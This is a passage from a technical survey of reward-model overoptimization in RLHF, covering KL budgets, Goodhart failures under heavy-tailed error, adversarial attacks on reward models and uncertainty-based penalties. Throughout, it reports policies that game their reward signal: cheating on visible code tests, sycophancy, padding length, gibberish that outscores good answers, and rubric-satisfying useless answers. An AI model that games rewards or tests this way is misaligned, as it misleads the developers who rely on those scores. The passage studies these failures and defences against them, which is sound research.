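Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the models often performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. In these methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size.

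Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which of these two formulas is better.

Underspecification again explains this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model assigns equal probability to those two responses, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does the same. The trained model may give each of them a probability of one half, or it may give nearly all the probability to the third response, which no annotator saw. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues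 found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Penalizing length changed which KL budgets gave the best summaries, but win rates still fell at high KL. This fits the evidence on bias substitution, although Rafailov and colleagues did not identify what the policies exploited instead of length.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues left open how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a simple model. It has a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of them suits any given prompt. The policy may use M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows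 nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain Δ then satisfies

Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. Moving the policy K nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the comparisons. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better on average than the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

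They advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If M is 100,000 and p is 0.01, log(pM) is 6.9 nats, which corresponds to best-of-N sampling with N = 2,700. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats, which would support an N roughly ten times larger. Developers can't calculate the budget itself from this rule, because the constant in front of the logarithm is unknown and p is an idealisation that nobody can measure directly.

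Additional data helps little in this model. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper bound only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The model is pessimistic because it assumes that the rewards are independent. Under that assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises to similar responses. The bound also applies to the best achievable gain, so it levels off at high K and does not describe the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

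The experiments are therefore needed to show whether the formula applies to real models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses each and found the N with the highest gold reward. They then fitted the height of this peak with four functions of M. For the smallest proxy, the fits explained these shares of the variation:

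| Function of M | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

Growth is clearly much slower than √M, but it is less certain whether √(log M) or log M describes it better. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) did better in the tests.

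These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. The team also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, and adding comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect. The team didn't update a policy in these tests. It used best-of-N and simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, which can't produce the new kinds of text that a trained policy might write.

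### When a KL penalty fails to protect

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold reward much like stopping training early. Training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence did not change. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher, so the gap between the two widened. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

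Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that in some cases keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy very small gives no protection. They write the learned reward as true quality plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error makes the starting policy's rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting one.

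The proof builds a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose it gives responses scoring above t with probability 5/t. They add at least 5 points to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

| Threshold t | Probability under the new policy | KL if the starting probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
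|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.80 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 4.97 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 nats | 5.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the responses become more extreme. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, so a penalty would hardly discourage a change of 0.07 nats. With the light tail, the same gain always requires about 5 nats.

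The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy could then gain more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

They also give conditions under which the penalty works. If error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. This result requires independence. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is zero except for middling responses (those with quality between −1 and 1), where it averages zero with standard deviation 2. A response scoring above 6 is over a million times more likely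 to be a middling one with a large positive error than an excellent one. Raising the required score further can't lift average quality above 1.

Researchers only partly know whether real reward models meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but a sample of 16,000 contains little information about one-in-a-million responses.

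A reward model's errors are probably not independent of response quality. If they were, overoptimization shouldn't happen under the light-tailed conditions, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. The faulty answers in the best-of-N example fit this pattern, since scores have only a negligible chance of exceeding 8 but the large errors all fall on poor answers.

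Capping the reward removes the heavy-tail problem, since no rare response can then contribute an unlimited amount, but it doesn't remove the dependence between error and quality. Tiwari and colleagues' policy reached the maximum step score of 1 while solving none of its problems. Penalties based on uncertainty are meant to reduce the error itself instead of limiting how far the policy moves.

### Benchmark accuracy and the final policy

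RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results much better than reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for both methods, and detailed figures for these models show where the two sets of results diverge.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after best-of-16 | Average after reinforcement learning (54.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
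| Same lineage, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on reversed preferences (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. In the first row, reward models 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies that performed almost equally well, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models.

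The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting answers and among the worst for training. They could evidently rank what the starting policy wrote, so their difficulty probably arose as the policy changed during training. Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning can move much further from it. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, but they don't establish its cause. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

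Even the correlation with best-of-N depends on the policy. The team chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing among them mattered less.

Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a generative judge will train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some creative-writing judges to give only a verdict and others to reason first. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes on stories. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. The team then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached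 a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

The runs with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy show that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with this improved judge peaked at an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original judge was at 542. With the trained verdict-only judge, the policy peaked at 961. In a separate experiment, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than the fully trained one.

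Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, as Gao and colleagues found for ordinary reward models. The comparison between reasoning and verdict-only judges is harder to interpret because the team also trained them with different algorithms. The gold judge gives only verdicts and was trained the same way as the verdict-only judges, so it may share some of their errors and overrate policies trained on their scores. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

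## Responses searched for to fool the model

Accuracy on a benchmark is an average over responses that people collected without regard to their scores. An adversarial test measures the largest error that a search can find. If e(x, y) is the number of points by which a reward model overrates response y to prompt x, the two quantities are

average error = mean of e(x, y) over a sample of responses

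adversarial error = largest e(x, y) among the responses the search tries

A reward model that greatly overrates one response in a thousand can have a small average error but a huge adversarial error. A better search can only raise the measured adversarial error, so any measured value is a lower bound on the worst case. Finding one overrated response proves that the model has a fault, but a search that finds none may have been too weak.

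### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model ranked first on RewardBench 2. A language model writes a response, a fixed rule replaces its tokens with others so that the text loses its meaning, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

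The team tried two replacement rules and repeated the experiment on a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They sampled eight responses to each of 100 new prompts and compared them with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Llama-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
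| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Searched-for gibberish, first rule | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Searched-for gibberish, second rule | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The averages are comparable within each reward model because they cover the same prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 16 points means GPT-5's answer has about a one in ten million chance of being better. The winning responses are repeated word fragments from several languages, mixed with pieces of code.

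The control responses, sequences of 2,048 random tokens, are very unlike anything in the preference data, yet none beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't earn a high score, and neither does the replacement rule. Before reinforcement learning, responses passed through the second rule averaged −18.2, and about 1% beat the reference. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same contrast in a process reward model, which scored random tokens low and optimised ones high. A developer who tested the Skywork model only on random text would have wrongly concluded that it handles gibberish well.

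The high score also depends on length. For the first rule and the Llama-based model, Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions. The shortest averaged below zero, and the average stayed below GPT-5's 17.5 at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. This may be because the search received scores only for finished responses, so it wasn't optimizing the scores of shorter pieces. A search with a lower length limit might find short gibberish that scores well.

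Ordinary training is less likely to produce such text because it keeps the KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off. With a penalty of 0.02 points per nat, a KL divergence of about 1,300 nats, or 0.6 nats per token over 2,048 tokens, would cancel the second rule's 26-point advantage. Most gibberish would diverge by more than that, although repetitive text would diverge less because language models predict it easily. The experiment is better evidence of how large a top-ranked model's errors can be than of what a policy would normally learn to write.

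### Readable answers that score too high

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for poor responses among those a language model would write without any scrambling. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise poor responses during the search, because asking people about each one would be too slow. The searching policy gets the highest reward when the target reward model scores a response above the starting policy's average and the second model scores it very low. This works because large disagreements between the two models tend to indicate low quality, although small ones are a poor indicator of it.

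The team attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. An attack counted as a success if the reward model ranked the response found by the search above the other response in the pair and a judge ranked them the opposite way.

| Reward model | Example of a weakness | Success rate judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
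| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced a response. The language models saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate ranges from 24% to 83% depending on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that these responses fool language models too. If so, the human figure would be the most reliable, even with its standard error of about five points.

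Ordinary overoptimization rarely produced such clear failures. The team trained other policies only to maximise the target's score, for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. Annotators judged that these policies fooled the three reward models only 18 to 24% of the time. In a simulated version of the experiment with a gold reward model, policies trained this way often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

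Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This fits the evidence that training leaves much about the scores undetermined, so each model has its own faults. But the method also makes transfer unlikely. During the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion one served as the second model, so the policy would have received little reward for a response that fooled both. We therefore can't infer from Adv-RM how many faults reward models share.

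### Retraining on what the search finds

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attack to improve their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three leading ones. In each round, they paired about 1,000 responses found by the attack with ordinary responses to the same prompts, labelled the ordinary ones as preferred, and added the pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

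Policies trained on the retrained model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a standard reward model, according to language-model judges. The retrained model's accuracy on RewardBench was slightly higher (84.0%, compared with 83.3%). In the simulated version, the best gold reward rose only a little, so the main benefit was that gold reward declined more slowly. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the searched-for responses are too similar to one another. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

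The attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence of general robustness, because the same kind of search produced the training pairs. The retrained model may have learned to reject only what this search tends to find. The search also depends on disagreement between the two reward models, so it would miss any response that both overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The longer reinforcement learning runs are better evidence, since an ordinary policy isn't trained to find responses on which the models disagree.

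Retraining on one kind of bad answer can help with others, but usually not by much. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested this with deceptive answers that were deliberately written instead of found by search, such as legal advice with its necessary caveats removed. They fine-tuned eight reward models on a mixture of general preference data and pairs containing these answers. With the better of two mixtures, accuracy rose by an average of 7 points on the kinds of deception each model had handled worst and 2 points on the rest.

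Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model's own scores to guide a search for responses it misjudged, then retrained it on them. They tested the retrained model on four kinds of edit not used in the search: padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters. On average it lost less accuracy than a standard model, but it did slightly worse with capital letters. These edits were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a new search would find responses that the retrained model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim universal robustness.

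### Attacks the model was not trained on

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Adv-RM's evaluation left out the standard attacks on language models. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models, each against one kind of attack, and tested each model on the other kinds. They did not test Adv-RM itself.

Three of the attacks edit a worse response step by step, keeping the edits that raise its score. They stop when it outscores the better response or after 512 steps. One attack adds typing errors and shuffles words, another swaps tokens using the reward model's gradients, and the third swaps in words that are plausible according to a language model. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the better response and succeeds if the score rises by any amount. The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench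 2 whose responses every model had ranked correctly before the attacks.

| Trained against | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
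| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.2% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Every kind of training lowered the success rate of every attack, but usually only slightly when the attack differed from the one used in training. Plausible word swaps still worked at least 96% of the time. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, which helped Wu and colleagues' model on reworded benchmark pairs, gave almost no protection against responses found by search. The combined training did raise the average number of steps per attack, from 98 to 276 for typing errors and from 49 to 83 for plausible word swaps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

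A weak search can make a model look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine. They trained one version against typing errors and attacked it with two search budgets:

| Retriever | Success rate, up to about 8,000 candidates | Success rate, up to about 131,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
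| Trained against typing errors | 9.3% | 78.0% |

A search with sixteen times the budget succeeds against the retrained model more often than the smaller search did against the original, so adversarial training seems to have nearly solved the problem only when tested with the smaller budget. Similarly, the attack failed in Adv-RM's second round, but a longer or differently designed search might have succeeded.

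Larger reward models are not reliably harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and found that attacks using typing errors succeeded on 86% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion one and 84% for the 8-billion one. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation, so a model that is more resistant to overoptimisation in ordinary training may not be more resistant to a deliberate attack.

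### What retraining does for the policy

Partial robustness can still improve reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined adversarial training. At the stronger of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the second policy's answers 46% of the time and the first's 40%, with the rest tied. The second policy also stayed closer to its starting point. A reward model with stronger adversarial training also produced a better policy than the standard one, although its average benchmark accuracy was almost the same (67.1%, compared with 66.9%) and its loss on held-out preference pairs was slightly higher. Higher accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

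Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did test Adv-RM, as one of several defences against three known problems. These are the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Policy | Sycophancy | Average length in a summarisation-style test (tokens) | Cheating on visible code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
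| Standard reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |

Adv-RM prevented 60% of the rise in sycophancy, 72% of the rise in length and 39% of the rise in cheating. It did better than the KL penalty alone, but the policy still cheated on more than a third of the coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest of these increases to biases that the two reward models share because they learned from the same data. Their own search, which doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, produced somewhat better training pairs, and retraining on them reduced cheating to 32.3%.

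They also argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. They instead use a classifier that reads the reward model's hidden state and reduces the reward for suspicious responses, which lowered cheating to 18.4%. But the classifier stays fixed while the policy trains, so it is also a one-time fix. Its advantage must come from something else, such as the extra information in the hidden state. The classifier also protects less well against problems it wasn't trained on. In a separate comparison, one trained only on sycophancy reduced cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%.

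Written rubrics have similar weaknesses. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical tasks with rubrics, then answer each task twice, once honestly and once as uselessly as possible while still meeting the criteria. They classed nearly 99% of the rubrics as exploitable, although this includes cases where the honest answer scored higher by less than 0.20. They repaired each rubric at most twice and kept it even if the useless answer still scored higher. With this step added, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 2.7 points higher on HealthBench Professional, a test written by physicians, than a version that improved its tasks and rubrics without an adversary.

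## Uncertainty estimates and calibration

Several methods pair a reward model's score with an estimate of how wrong it might be, as BetaPRM does for step scores. Developers can then lower the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain, or have a person or a stronger model check those answers.

### Label noise and missing data

A reward model may predict a preference probability of 0.5 because annotators are evenly split between two answers, or because the training data contain little like either of them. Statisticians call uncertainty from noisy labels aleatoric and uncertainty from missing data epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data, and it should rise on unfamiliar text.

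*RewardUQ* gives a standard formula that separates the two. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p_θ be the probability of that choice predicted by a model with weights θ. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data, and across them the total variance of Y is

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)]

The first term is epistemic and measures how much the plausible models disagree. The second is aleatoric and measures the label noise they predict. If two plausible models both predict 0.5, the total is 0.25, all of it label noise. If they predict 0.05 and 0.95, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it comes from disagreement. Because the average prediction is the same in both cases, detecting missing data requires more than one plausible model.

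### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

The most direct way to get several plausible models is to train an ensemble of K reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. For each response, developers compute the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores:

r̄ = (1/K) · Σ r_k

s = √[Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)]

The standard deviation of an ensemble's scores is a useful measure of uncertainty only if its members score on a common baseline. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one member could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another member does. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 7 even though they agree on every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero.

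A full ensemble of K reward models takes K times as much compute and storage as a single model. A head ensemble needs much less, because its members share one frozen language model and each adds only a small trained network at the end. *RewardUQ* uses 20 such heads and can penalise each for moving away from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another. However, all the heads take the same hidden state as input, so none of them can use information missing from it.

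Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network too. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even LoRA ensembles need extra memory and computation, and looks for uncertainty estimates that developers can add to an already trained reward model.

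Dropout can estimate uncertainty with only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of the model's units, normally only during training. If it stays on during scoring, repeated runs on the same input give different scores, and the spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* does this with an implicit reward model, applying dropout just before the final layer with 20 random selections of units.

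### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head calculates the spread from a formula instead of training several members. The score is θ · z, where z is the hidden state and θ the list of weights in the head. Some directions in the space of weights strongly affect how well the model fits the training pairs, so the data determine the weights closely along them. In other directions, the weights can change a lot with little effect on the fit. The Laplace approximation describes this with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, whose spread depends on how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The curvature matrix and the resulting uncertainty for a response are

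H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights. The factor w is largest for pairs with nearly equal scores. *RewardUQ* leaves it out to keep the computation practical.

This method can detect the underspecification in the earlier example, whose two features are quality and length. Suppose there are 1,000 training pairs, and in each the preferred response is one unit better and one unit longer. With λ = 1 and no w, the standard deviation of the score difference is 0.03 for another pair of this kind, but 2.1 for a pair where one response is one unit worse and two units longer. The training pairs all differ in the same direction, so they do not determine the relative weights of quality and length.

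The calculation takes the hidden state as given. If the language model produces nearly the same hidden state for a correct proof and a flawed one, both get nearly the same score and uncertainty, even if the training data included few or no such proofs.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights instead. The variance of a score is then gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is the covariance of those weights. This variance includes uncertainty about how the network should compute its hidden states.

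### Predicted variance

Some reward models output a variance alongside the score. In these models, the reward for each response is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean r(x, y) and variance s²(x, y). A higher variance moves the predicted preference probability towards 0.5, so training raises the variance for pairs where the annotators' choices look random. *RewardUQ* therefore classes this variance as aleatoric uncertainty.

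A predicted variance can help a reward model fit noisy labels, but it may not rise on unfamiliar text. The network learns the variance from the same pairs as the score, and the loss does not determine its value on other inputs. A model trained on English chat could give a legal answer in Korean a high score and a low variance, with no basis for either in its training data.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

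The most common way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the mean score:

penalised score = r̄ − k · s

The developer chooses k, which sets how much disagreement counts against a response. Here are three answers to the same prompt, scored by a three-member ensemble, with k = 1:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
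| B: poor, overrated by one member | 5.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| C: poor, overrated by all three | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

Between A and B, B has the higher mean and A has the higher penalised score. C scores higher than both on either measure. No value of k can put A ahead of C, because the members disagree equally little about A and C.

A penalty can raise average quality as well as reduce risk. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the earlier formula for expected quality under best-of-N gives 1.6 for a score of 2.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.5 for a score of 2.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 2.

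### One formula for several penalties

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance (this λ is unrelated to the one in the Bayesian head).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who shifts this distribution towards low rewards. The adversary pays β for each nat of KL divergence from p. The worst-case score is then

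r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Applied to answer B, the two versions give:

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
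|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −21.25 |

For small β, the normal approximation falls far below 1.0, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

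Hahami and colleagues also propose setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that developers have one less constant to tune. This can make the variance penalty very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in many of their runs, which would make λ, the weight on the variance penalty, equal to 50. A variance of only 0.1 would then lower a response's score by 5 points. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-N tests, λ = 0.5 worked best. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two constants need not be equal, and they report no experiments.

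Their derivation also shows that the penalty depends on choosing to guard against an adversary. Without an adversary, a common probabilistic interpretation of RLHF adds the variance divided by 2β to the mean, so uncertain responses get a bonus. In this framework, the mean already includes any discount for noisy scores, such as the one in the example with expected qualities of 1.6 and 0.5.

### Early tests of ensembles

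Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that ensemble disagreement was a weak predictor of error. They trained the members of each ensemble from the same pretrained language model, using human comparisons of summaries. They first tested whether uncertainty could identify the comparisons most worth labelling. An algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and selected the one it estimated to be most informative, until it had selected 4,096. They tried three selection rules, two of which used the ensemble, and none did significantly better than random selection.

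Researchers replaced human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on all the data, so they knew the true probability of each choice. The rank correlation between disagreement among ensemble members and the size of the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

The averaged predictions of Gleave and Irving's reward model ensemble were well calibrated. Calibration compares averages over many pairs, so it doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty estimates identify which individual predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar for their disagreement to identify errors reliably, because they all started from the same pretrained model.

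Coste and colleagues got much more positive results. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its labels. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Simple averaging also raised it, so the gains did not all come from penalising disagreement. If five ensemble members make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the typical error by more than half. Penalising disagreement helped most with noisy labels, where gold reward eventually fell when responses were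 selected by the mean score, but not when they were selected by the lowest score or with a variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The ensembles still helped when the reward model was nearly as large as the policy.

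Yang and colleagues used a similar set-up to test the Laplace approximation on a proxy with 70 million parameters. The gold reward of the single model's choices fell when N was large, and subtracting the standard deviation or the variance from its reward improved the results considerably. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and combining it with the Laplace approximation did better still.

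Dividing the variance by the number of ensemble members assumes that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have a variance of 4, this gives their average a variance of 0.8. If all five make the same error, the correct variance is still 4, so adding members makes the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

### Errors that every member shares

The ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' set-up are likely to make different errors, because random label reversals don't favour any style of answer. Human annotators may have consistent preferences, such as for longer answers, and every member trained on their choices can learn the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion.

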